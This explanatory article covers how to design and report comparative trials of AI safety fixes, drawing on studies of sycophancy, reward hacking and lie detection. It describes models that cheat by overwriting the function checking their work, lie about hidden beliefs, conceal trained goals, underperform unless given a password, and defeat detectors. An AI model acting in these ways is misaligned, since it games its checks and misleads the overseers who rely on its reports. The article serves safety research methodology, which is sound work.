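# Designing comparative trials of safety interventions for AI models and reporting null results

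## What a comparative trial of safety interventions is

A comparative trial of safety interventions is an experiment that tests several proposed fixes for one fault on the same AI models, using the same measurements and comparing each fix with a shared control. The fault might be that a chatbot helps with crimes or invents sources. The fix might be further training, a filter, a change to the model's internal workings or a sentence added to its instructions. Medical researchers have compared rival treatments this way for decades. In AI safety, most teams still test their own fix in their own way, so anyone choosing between fixes has to compare results from separate papers.

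A developer may find that her chatbot is sycophantic: it can answer a question correctly, but drops the answer once the user states a false belief. Plenty of remedies have been published. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose SMART, which searches for good lines of reasoning and then trains the model on them. They tested it on three models of about 7 billion parameters, using a public question set called SycophancyEval. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method that retunes a small number of neurons, tested on Google's Gemma-2 with a different set of benchmarks. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) adds a training method for scientific question answering, with its own test. All three report success. There is also plenty of work on other safety problems. Arb Research's annual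 survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, organises some 800 links to separate pieces of work.

Two papers that test the same remedies can rank them in opposite orders. Beigi and colleagues compared SMART with two older methods. One is fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. The other, pinpoint tuning, retrains only the few internal components most responsible for caving to the user. When a user challenged a correct answer, the model Qwen2.5 stayed truthful 13.2% of the time; pinpoint tuning raised this to 39.6% and SMART to 59.6%. When the question itself contained the user's error, synthetic data raised truthfulness from 11.5% to 21.6%, and SMART raised it to 50.3%. A year later Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*,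 applied the same three methods and one of their own to a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B. Untreated, it changed its answer under pressure 23% of the time. Synthetic data cut that to 1%, pinpoint tuning to 3%, their own method to 4%, and SMART only to 17%.

Neither ranking is conclusive. Beigi and colleagues designed SMART, and they never compared the two older methods directly with each other. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each model once, ran no statistical test between methods, and rebuilt SMART in a way that differed from the published version, which could explain part of the gap. Their ranking also depended on the prompt. When the prompt also asked the model to predict how others would answer, sycophancy was 19% after pinpoint tuning and 16% after SMART.

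### Why separate studies cannot be ranked

Results from one model often do not hold for another. Mytsyk and colleagues' method cut sycophancy by 19 points on SmolLM3-3B, but on the same test it made no clear difference to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. This is partly because models start from different levels. Qwen3-4B was sycophantic only 10% of the time before any treatment, so there was little to fix. Sometimes the fault itself does not appear consistently in other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. They reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

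The tests for sycophancy also differ. Some researchers give the model a description of the user and check whether its answers change, while others have a second model label the sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that each approach defines sycophancy differently. Scores can vary widely even on the same test. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran one model through three widely used testing packages with nominally identical settings, and the scores spanned 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Both ranges are larger than the 19-point effect just described.

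Unequal tuning is harder for readers to detect. Authors have a strong incentive to adjust their own method until it works and to run rival methods without adjustment. Readers can best judge the size of this advantage when authors disclose it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to address ten faults, then compared the best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers. The agents could revise their methods for up to 48 hours, while the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to call this a direct comparison.

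The result of a trial can depend on the baseline, the condition that a fix has to beat. A common baseline is a plain instruction not to be sycophantic, which can be very easy to beat. *SWAY* (2026) reports that such an instruction left most models' sycophancy largely unchanged and made some models worse. Mytsyk and colleagues cite work from the UK AI Security Institute in which turning the user's assertion into a neutral question did better than the plain instruction, so a fix that beats the instruction might still lose to the rewording. The result can also depend on the behaviour being tested. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering (altering the model's internal activations while it writes) matched or beat prompting on personality traits and misalignment, but did much worse at imitating public figures.

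An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline alone can mislead readers. Suppose three papers report on fixes A, B and C. All three teams used the same model and questions, and the untreated model caves on 50% of the questions. Each team applied its fix to the untreated model but chose its own baseline.

| Fix | Baseline in its own paper | Caving rate at that baseline | Caving rate with the fix | Reduction the paper reports | Reduction from a shared control (50%) |
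|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untreated model | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 30 points |
| B | Model with a one-line warning | 35% | 15% | 20 points | 35 points |
| C | Model with a carefully written prompt | 22% | 10% | 12 points | 40 points |

Going by the papers, A is the best fix and C the worst. Against one control the order reverses. Switching from points to proportions does not help. Chen and colleagues, for example, report how much of the available room for improvement a method uses up:

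$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

For a fault whose ideal rate is zero, this equals the reduction divided by the baseline rate. The three papers would then report 60%, 57% and 55%, still in the wrong order, whereas the shared control gives 60%, 70% and 80%. The formula corrects for models that start at different levels, but not for teams that chose different baselines for comparison. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by always using the untrained model as their baseline. A reader of the invented papers could instead compare the final rates of 20%, 15% and 10%, but only because all three papers used the same model and the same test.

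Finally, the developer mostly reads about fixes that worked, because teams are less likely to write up failures. Selection also happens within a single project. The best result Chen and colleagues report for each fault is the highest score among roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it, as they acknowledge.

### The basic terms

A comparative trial deals with these problems by holding everything constant except the intervention. An *intervention* is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to reduce a specified harmful or unwanted behaviour; fine-tuning on synthetic examples is one. An *arm* is one of the conditions in the trial, such as SmolLM3-3B after pinpoint tuning.

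The trial compares every intervention against a *control* arm, usually the untreated model. Some questions need two controls. *Steering RL Training* describes a test of ways to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a trick instead of doing the task. The model, Qwen3-4B, could pass coding exercises by overwriting the function that checked its work. It cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems when trained with this loophole open and no intervention, and on almost none when trained with the loophole closed. The open-loophole control shows how much the model cheats without an intervention, and the closed-loophole control shows the level that a complete fix should reach.

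The *primary outcome* is the measurement, chosen in advance, on which the main conclusion rests, such as the share of correct answers that a model abandons after the user objects. Choosing it in advance matters because an intervention can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Beigi and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic data accepted 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections, compared with 65% to 80% for SMART. A team that chose its primary outcome after seeing the results could report either method as the better one.

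A *held-out test* is one that the developers of the interventions never see or tune against. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from their agents and never mentioned it in the agents' instructions. Held-out tests help catch interventions that look successful on a familiar test but fail elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further alignment training brought GPT-4o's misaligned answers close to zero on the standard test, but the misbehaviour returned on 2 of 8 questions when the prompt resembled the original harmful training data.

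An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's outputs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) uses one, along with human checks, to compare training methods, and warns that the judge may introduce errors.

A *training run* is one complete execution of a training method from one random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Runs with different seeds produce different models. *Steering RL Training* tested an intervention that penalised whatever a monitor flagged as cheating. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs, so a team that trained only once could have reported either a success or a failure.

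A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to show a flaw so that they can test methods on it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many earlier model organisms did not reliably hold the belief they were supposed to be hiding. They then built 13 that say the opposite of what they believe.

*Pre-registration* is a dated, unalterable public record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, made before the data are collected. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) pre-registered the protocol for its main phase on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The practice remains rare in AI safety evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) calls on conferences, journals and funders to make it standard for experiments on AI agents.

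A *null result* does not show the expected effect. It may be informative, or the study may have been too weak to detect the effect. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) reported a null result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors they had trained barely beat models they had only prompted to spot lies.

### Comparing interventions is different from comparing models

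Much published safety testing compares models. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 leading models from four companies, with cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These results help a customer choose a product, but they are much less useful to a developer, because the models differ in size, data and training, and nobody can tell which difference produced a lower rate.

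An intervention trial starts from one model and changes one thing. The same benchmark includes a comparison that comes closer to this. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, far less than the related model R1-Zero, and the benchmark's paper links the gap to R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Comparing two finished models is still a poor substitute for a trial, because an outsider did not control how they were made and has only one of each.

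### Where the design comes from and who uses it

In a multi-arm clinical trial, doctors assign patients at random to one of several treatments or to a single control group. Sharing the control group saves the expense of a separate one for each treatment and means that every treatment is compared with the same patients. Behavioural scientists have adapted the design to test many ways of changing a behaviour in one population at once. AI researchers have an advantage over both because they can copy a model exactly and start every arm from the same model. Training runs and the sampling of answers still introduce random variation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers guidance on randomised trials, but it covers how AI systems affect human performance rather than how well a safety intervention works on a model.

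One-off comparisons of interventions under a common protocol are fairly easy to find. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried a range of techniques on a suite of models that lie, and got the best results from generic anti-deception training and from prompts that encourage honesty. *Steering RL Training* compares several interventions, with two controls and three training runs per condition. A related paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a medical conversation setting that partly rewards the model for sycophancy. These studies have most of the parts of a comparative trial, but the researchers are often testing a method of their own.

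The work by Chen and colleagues comes closest in scale. Every method their agents proposed got the same budget, about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the result and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. But the agents could read one another's scores and build on the leading method, so this was a search for good interventions rather than a trial of a fixed list. The team tested the human ideas more like a trial, implementing 30 of them as written and training each with three seeds.

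As of October 2026, no organisation appears to run a standing programme of such trials, regularly taking in new interventions and testing them under a fixed protocol, though companies may do so privately. The outside evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* measure what models can do, look for bad behaviour and review companies' safety procedures, rather than comparing interventions. Short notice would make such trials difficult for them. One researcher told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, which is little time to test one finished model, let alone to train and compare a dozen altered copies.

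## Choosing the question, the interventions and the controls

The best method for reducing sycophancy depends on the model, the users and what the developer would otherwise do. The developer with the sycophantic chatbot can make her question answerable by specifying the behaviour, the models, the conditions of use, the comparison and the decision that depends on the result. Clinical researchers similarly specify the patients, the treatment, the comparator and the outcome. She might ask whether fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on synthetic examples lowers the share of correct factual answers it abandons when a user objects by at least five percentage points, compared with the instruction she already uses. If so, she will pay for the retraining; otherwise, she will keep the instruction. She sets the threshold at five points because a smaller gain would not repay the cost.

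Which intervention ranks higher can depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Wang and colleagues, who work mostly on Anthropic's Claude models, consider an auditor who asks a model about its goals several times and checks any confession, so she needs only one honest answer. In four of their five test settings, sampling four answers from a model with an honesty prompt was more likely to produce an honest one than sampling a single answer from a model fine-tuned for honesty. But a company that wants to deploy an honest model cannot ask four times and keep the best reply, and fine-tuning did better on single answers.

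### Controls and what each one rules out

Every trial needs the untouched model as a control, to show how often the fault occurs and how much an intervention changes that rate. But an intervention can beat the untouched model and still be a poor choice, because a fix that takes far fewer resources might have worked as well. Any disturbance of the model might also have had the same effect.

The usual way to check for a simpler fix is to try a prompt. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) measured how often models that can call software tools, such as one that filters job applicants, proposed a harmful call. They looked for a direction in the model's activations associated with harmful calls, then steered the model the opposite way. In Llama-3.1-70B, steering with a direction carried over from a smaller model cut harmful calls from 48% of responses to 13%. On the same requests, the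 rate was 4% without steering when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) included a short paragraph telling the model to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests. The study's three LLM judges disagreed widely about how many calls were harmful, but the paragraph beat steering under all three. Steering did better in Llama-3.1-8B, where 43% of responses were harmful, compared with 54% with the paragraph and 70% with neither.

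Bonás and colleagues wanted to know whether steering transfers between models and languages, so they did not present these figures as a comparison of steering and prompting. A developer choosing between the two would want that comparison, along with a check on whether the paragraph also makes the model refuse legitimate requests.

Side effects can matter more than the target behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used both steering and prompts to bring out unwanted traits in Llama 3.1 8B, such as deception and manipulation. Trait strength averaged 71 out of 100 with steering and 69 with prompts, so a trial that measured only the trait would have found little difference between the methods. But across all the behaviours they tested, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers averaged about 80.

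A *sham control* tests whether any similar disturbance to the model would have had the same effect as the intervention. The model receives the same kind and amount of processing, without the part that is supposed to cause the effect. For a training method, the sham is the same amount of training on neutral data. For steering, it is a vector of the same size in a random direction.

Bonás and colleagues steered each of six models along three random directions. In five of the models, this changed the rate of harmful calls by less than two points. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, random steering with the safety paragraph in place lowered the rate from 54% to between 39% and 43%. A team that steered this model along a "safety direction" and saw a 12-point fall would have done no better than a random direction, and comparing the result only with the unsteered model would not have shown this.

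A random direction is a fairly easy sham to beat, so Bonás and colleagues added shams that resembled the intervention more closely. They built one direction by the usual method, but after shuffling the labels that marked responses as harmful. In Llama-3.1-70B, pushing towards harm along this shuffled direction raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the 27.5 points from the real one. They built another direction using only whether the model had called any tool. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against that direction cut harmful calls by 28 points, compared with 27 for the original intervention, so knowing which calls were harmful had added no measurable benefit.

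The intervention could still be useful to a developer, since it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by only about 2.5 points. But the sham interventions that more closely resemble it undermine the explanation that the direction encodes harmfulness. Someone who believed that explanation would expect the intervention to work in settings where a general reluctance to call tools would not.

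The last kind of control is current practice: the training, prompts and filters that the developer already uses. It rules out gains that vanish once the usual protections are in place. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety add-on on models that read both images and text and had already had safety training. The add-on monitors the answer as the model writes it and switches on a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, when the text starts to look unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 86.6 out of 100 on five safety tests without the add-on and 88.9 with it. This 2.3-point gain is what a developer would actually get, and it looks small because current practice had already dealt with most of the problem.

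Each control takes as much testing as an intervention, so a small trial may not have room for all of them. Which ones to keep depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A developer deciding what to ship needs the comparisons with current practice and a simple prompt, while a researcher who claims to know why a method works needs the sham control.

### When to test combinations

Developers rarely use one safeguard alone, and the combined effect of two safeguards is not always the sum of their separate effects. Both safeguards may deal with the same cases, so that the second contributes little, or one may interfere with the other. A trial should include an arm that combines two safeguards when someone would plausibly deploy them together.

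The smallest complete design for two interventions is a two-by-two factorial, which tests neither intervention, each alone, and both together. Bonás and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B cover all four conditions, although they did not set out to run a factorial. The figures are the share of responses with a harmful call.

| | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| No safety paragraph | 69.5% | 42.8% |
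| Safety paragraph | 53.9% | 16.9% |

Steering removed about 27 points without the paragraph and 37 points with it. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

$$(16.9 - 53.9) - (42.8 - 69.5) = -37.0 + 26.7 = -10.3$$

A value of zero would mean that the effects add. Here the combined improvement was about 10 points larger than the sum of the separate improvements, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The 800 responses in each cell come from only 40 scenarios, many of them closely related, and the confidence intervals for the two steering effects overlap heavily (16 to 34 points without the paragraph and 21 to 51 with it).

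A factorial design also uses its data twice, because all four cells contribute to both the average effect of steering (32 points here) and the average effect of the paragraph. This is useful only when the interaction is small. If two interventions cancelled each other out, an average over all four cells would not describe any system that someone could deploy.

Each added intervention doubles the number of arms in a full factorial trial, so ten interventions would need 1,024. A practical trial tests most interventions individually, along with a few pairs specified in advance.

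### Rules for a fair comparison

**Equal tuning effort.** Each intervention should get the same search budget and the same rule for choosing its settings, but should not be forced to use the same settings as the others. Bonás and colleagues compared two steering directions for Ministral-3-14B, one borrowed from a smaller model and one computed in Ministral itself. At the strength chosen for the borrowed direction, the model's own direction cut harmful calls by 10.5 points and the borrowed one by 7.7. When the same selection rule chose a strength for each, it chose a much lower one for the model's own direction, which then cut harmful calls by only 2.8 points. The first comparison shows which direction does more at a fixed strength, while the second shows which complete method works better, which is what a developer needs to know. Sham controls should not be tuned separately, because a sham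 has to match the strength of the intervention it stands in for.

Tuning on the final test gives a method a hidden advantage. SafeRI's adapter stays on for a set number of tokens (words or parts of words) after the detector raises an alarm. Ma and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12 tokens and chose 8. At 12, the safety average was 86.5, no better than the untouched model's. They compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used to compare SafeRI with its rivals, and they report searches of this kind only for SafeRI. On Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI's safety average was only 0.03 points higher than DPO's and 0.8 points higher than SafeProbing's. DPO is a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and SafeProbing was the safest of the three published methods they rebuilt on that model. Tuning could explain either gap. SafeRI also led in general ability, by about 23 points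 over DPO and 10 over SafeProbing, and it would have kept these leads at any of the three settings.

**Equal compute.** Methods can differ greatly in the resources needed to build and run them. A trial can set a common ceiling, such as the half-hour of training that Chen and colleagues allowed each method, or compare only methods with similar needs. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) does the latter. It tests a way of editing a model's weights without training, and excludes fine-tuning for honesty as "a different cost class" because that needs labelled replies and more computation. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the study can't show a developer whether training is worth the extra resources, only which of the less demanding methods works best.

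Interventions should have equal access to data, so one that learns from a thousand labelled examples should not be compared with one that learns from fifty. The weight-editing study built its rival steering method from the same 50 prompts as its weight edit, half telling the model to lie and half telling it to be truthful. It also tried 15 combinations of steering layer and strength on each model, and rejected any that made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

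**Faithful implementation.** A reimplemented method can fail because the method is weak, because it does not suit the new model, or because the reimplementation is wrong. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce a lie detector from Apollo Research that reads truth or falsehood from a model's activations. Apollo's version had scored 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The closest reproduction scored 0.70 on Claude Haiku 3.5, and further adjustment raised this to 0.82. These scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Ma and colleagues had a similar problem when they adapted IMMUNE, a rival method, to Qwen3.5-9B. It scored 82.3 for safety, below the unmodified model's 86.6.

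Researchers can check their implementation of each method by reproducing its published result on the original model. Before the main test begins, they should also send the code and some sample outputs to the method's developers, who have an incentive to find mistakes that hurt their method. The researchers can publish any objections they do not accept.

These rules cannot make every comparison fair. The highest safety average in the SafeRI paper, 90.1, belongs to SafeWork-R1, a finished model with 72 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues list it only as an outside reference, because it started from a different model and its training data are not public. Nobody can tell how much of its score comes from its safety method and how much from its size. For controlled comparisons, they used rival methods rebuilt on Qwen3.5-9B and a version of their own adapter that was always switched on. The always-on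 version scored 89.4 on safety, slightly higher than SafeRI, but its general ability fell from 67.9 to 60.4, while SafeRI's fell only to 67.6. Because both arms use the same adapter, these differences come from how it is switched.

### A worked case: Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

Wang and colleagues' November 2025 study shows most of these choices in practice. They asked which techniques make a model more honest, and which detect its lies, when nobody can check the answers. They therefore banned *task-specific supervision*, meaning labels, examples or other guidance that required an understanding of the test settings. A technique could still learn from unrelated data, such as general true and false statements. Without the ban, a technique could score well by learning the answers to the test, and it would then be useless to an auditor who does not know them.

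Two of the five settings used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7. The other three used a model that researchers had trained to lie or to hide something.

| Setting | What the model does | Result with the interventions |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Makes false statements when its assigned role encourages them | Near or above 80% honest |
| Harm Pressure | Gives wrong answers when the user hints at a harmful purpose | Near or above 80% honest, from 0% |
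| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing of it | Near or above 80% honest |
| Password Lock | Does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password | Recovers 58% of the unlocked performance |
| Auditing game | Hides a goal that it acquired in training | 36% honest with fine-tuning, 10% with prompting |

In MASK, Secret Side Constraint and the auditing game, an LLM judge given the relevant facts decided whether each reply was honest. Harm Pressure and Password Lock needed a different rule, because a wrong answer might be an ordinary mistake rather than a lie. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions the model got right at least 75% of the time without the pressure to lie. They counted the treated model as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure stayed within 20 percentage points of that level.

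Averaged over the five settings, the models were honest 27% of the time without any intervention. The best single intervention was fine-tuning on examples of a model confessing, such as a car-repair adviser admitting that its instructions tell it to play down brake faults. This raised honesty to 52%, and adding a prompt that put the model into an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Testing each intervention separately would not have identified this combination, because the prompt that worked best on its own, a long one with 128 examples, worked less well with fine-tuning than other prompts did.

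Several more elaborate methods did worse than plain training and prompting:

- Steering along an "honesty" direction helped, but less than fine-tuning.
- Adding random noise to the activations generally did nothing, except in Password Lock, where it worked extremely well.
- Training a separate honest persona brought no clear gain over ordinary honesty training. The two personas influenced each other, and the honest one still lied sometimes.
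- Fine-tuning while steering the model towards dishonesty, so that it would learn to compensate, did not beat prompting.

The controls make the main result more convincing. Any further training might have stopped the three specially trained models from lying, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on computer code, general instructions and ordinary web text. Honesty training had a clearly larger effect than any of these controls. The controls also matter for Harm Pressure, because the researchers had selected questions that the original model got wrong. An intervention that merely changed its answers at random could only have raised the score.

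Password Lock is weaker evidence. If random noise restores the model's performance, its bad answers are fragile, and improving them may have little to do with honesty. Wang and colleagues also doubt whether those answers count as lies. Cooney and colleagues found the same problem in many models trained to deceive, where what the model believes has not been verified.

Results for lie detection were closer together. Wang and colleagues measured it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Asking the model whether its own statement was false scored 0.82 on average. Asking a version with honesty training and the honesty prompt scored 0.88, so the number of wrongly ordered pairs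 fell from 18 in 100 to 12. Steering scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Scores varied widely between settings. When the lying models reasoned before they answered, a detector that saw only the answers scored 0.95 on MASK, 0.80 on Secret Side Constraint and 0.64 on Password Lock. Also showing it the reasoning raised scores by 0.01 to 0.04.

The error bars on the average honesty rates combine the standard error from each setting, $\sigma_i$:

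$$\text{standard error of the average} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \sigma_4^2 + \sigma_5^2}}{5}$$

If every setting had a standard error of 4 points, the average would have a standard error of 1.8. The formula treats these five settings as the only ones of interest. Results ranged from about a third honest in the auditing game to 80% elsewhere, so five other settings could easily have produced a different average, and the error bars do not include that variation. The 65% is also probably too high because it is the best of many combinations tried on the same settings. Although the training data obeyed the ban, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that half of it resembles the MASK setting.

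They urge caution about their negative results because some of the losing methods might do better with dedicated development. They tried many variants of fine-tuning, but derived their honesty direction from a single pair of examples, tested only a narrow range of steering strengths, and dropped activation-based lie detectors after poor early results in two settings. The study is good evidence that honesty training works better than shams in these models, but weaker evidence that steering and activation-based detectors are inferior.

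Wang and colleagues also say that their scores can be used to rank techniques but don't show whether any of them is good enough to use. An AUROC of 0.88, for instance, doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. Most of their detectors flagged about 5% of replies in ordinary conversations. Some of the flagged replies did contain errors, but nobody knew the true share, so they could not tell whether 5% was too many.

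## Choosing the test models and the measurements

The developer's chatbot is already sycophantic, so she can test fixes on it directly. Researchers testing fixes for deliberate deception or hidden goals can rarely do this, because they know of few models with these faults. Instead, they usually train a model to have the fault, called a model organism. Whether their conclusions apply to models that developed the fault in ordinary training depends on how closely the model organism resembles them.

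Model organisms are practical because the researchers know which fault they tried to install and still have the original model, which shows how a fully fixed model should behave. But a good result shows only that the fix works on a fault installed in that way. A trial on a fault that arose in ordinary training supports a stronger conclusion, at least for the models tested. In such a trial, though, the researchers have no clean copy of the model and must work out the right answers themselves.

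### Checking that a model organism has the fault

A model organism can show the behavior being studied without having the underlying fault. In their study for the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case it isn't lying, so if an intervention against lying doesn't change its answer, that isn't evidence against the intervention.

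Cooney and colleagues base their doubts about earlier model organisms on a survey of seven openly available families. The developers of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. Other developers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without stating it, but could not rule out that the models had learned to associate the word with the hints. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user is a man, or that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. But one model trained to assume the user is a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks.

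The team trained its own 13 models from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open model, and checked their beliefs in two ways. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. Because training had shaped the reasoning too, they also gave some of the models new tasks that drew on the belief without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models acted on the hidden belief in 60% of these tasks with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new maths questions. A model can often answer acceptably without using the belief, so a perfect score was unlikely.

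These checks changed the conclusions about several lie detectors. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements judged honest. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Models told to lie in a prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
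| Unrelated-questions classifier | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers whether it just lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Someone who tested only on prompted lies would have trusted all three detectors. An extra control, in which the researchers produced the secret about the user's gender with a prompt instead of training, helps explain the drop. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did little better than guessing, so they detect this kind of lie poorly whether it comes from prompting or training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its drop.

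An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying, which, as they acknowledge, favoured the judge. A trial should not let one arm use the same evidence that established the fault.

### How the training method changes the result

The way researchers install a fault in a model organism can determine the result, even when the model clearly has the fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used two base models of about a billion parameters each and seven training methods. Some methods used examples of the behaviour or documents describing it, while another worked the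 quirk into the model's original training data. The team then tried four tools meant to reveal a hidden quirk from a model's internals.

A quirk that shows more often is easier to find, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On a held-out test, nearly all the models showed their quirk at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's. The team also checked unrelated prompts, where the quirk appeared 0.14% of the time on average, and excluded one group of models because their ordinary answers revealed the quirk.

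The results still varied widely with the training method. The largest difference came from 96 additional models that learned a quirk from the answers of a model that already had it. One tool, which answers questions about a model's activations, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. The ranking of training methods also changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between the two base models, although quirks worked into the original training data were often among the hardest to find. Mixing in unrelated data, which was expected to make quirks harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with this tool, it lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Retraining with the data in a different order changed the results little, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation, though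 the team could check this only for the cake quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues tested tools for finding quirks rather than fixing them, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. The results of fixes may vary less with the training method. But a fix still has to act on whatever the training left in the model, and a trial with a single model organism can't show how much of the result is due to the fix and how much to the peculiarities of that model. It is safer to install the same fault by two or more methods, make sure it appears about equally often in each model, and report each model's result separately.

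### Faults from ordinary training

Some models already have a fault suitable for testing interventions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that Chinese developers trained to censor political subjects. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for example, Qwen3 models often state falsehoods but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

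The researchers had to build the answer key themselves. They generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics, collected five answers to each from Qwen3-32B, and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They then took 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, split them into individual facts, and had another company's model check each one. They dropped facts that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers, which left more than 1,500 for the 90 questions in the final test. The key's accuracy depends on the models that produced it, and because the researchers chose the questions Qwen3 answered least accurately, the scores do not measure how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

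On one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the best intervention was fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers per question, the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%, though no method removed all the falsehoods. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so these facts must have come from the model itself. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, a sham control, also made the answers more truthful, but by less. The researchers suggest that any further training may partly undo the censorship. When they replaced the answers in the chat data with ones written by DeepSeek, another Chinese model, honesty fell, so the choice of sham data can change the comparison.

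This is better evidence about real models than a result from a model organism, but it concerns only one kind of dishonesty. Censorship training may be unusually weak, as Casademunt and colleagues point out, so a method that overcomes it could fail on a model that conceals a goal. Their results for lie detection also differ from Cooney and colleagues'. Probes similar to Apollo's did nearly as well on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking as asking the model to check its own answers. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results disagree. Researchers should include a natural example alongside model organisms if one exists, and otherwise limit their claims to faults installed in the ways they tested.

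### Why one model is not enough

The same intervention can help one model and harm another. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied models that quietly alter what a document says when they disagree with it. The study used 940 pairs of documents written for it. The documents in each pair are identical except that one makes a claim the model should accept and the other makes a conflicting claim. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, whether or not it adds a separate note that the claim may be wrong.

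The researchers tried a simple fix on fifteen models, instructing them to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. The median model's faithfulness rose by 8.8 points, and GPT-4o's rose by 17.5. The researchers count five models as worse off, with changes of −6.6, −5.2, −2.1, −0.3 and 0.0 points, although the last is no change. With 940 documents, the drops of 0.3 and 2.1 points are small enough to be chance, but the drops of 5.2 and 6.6 points are harder to attribute to chance.

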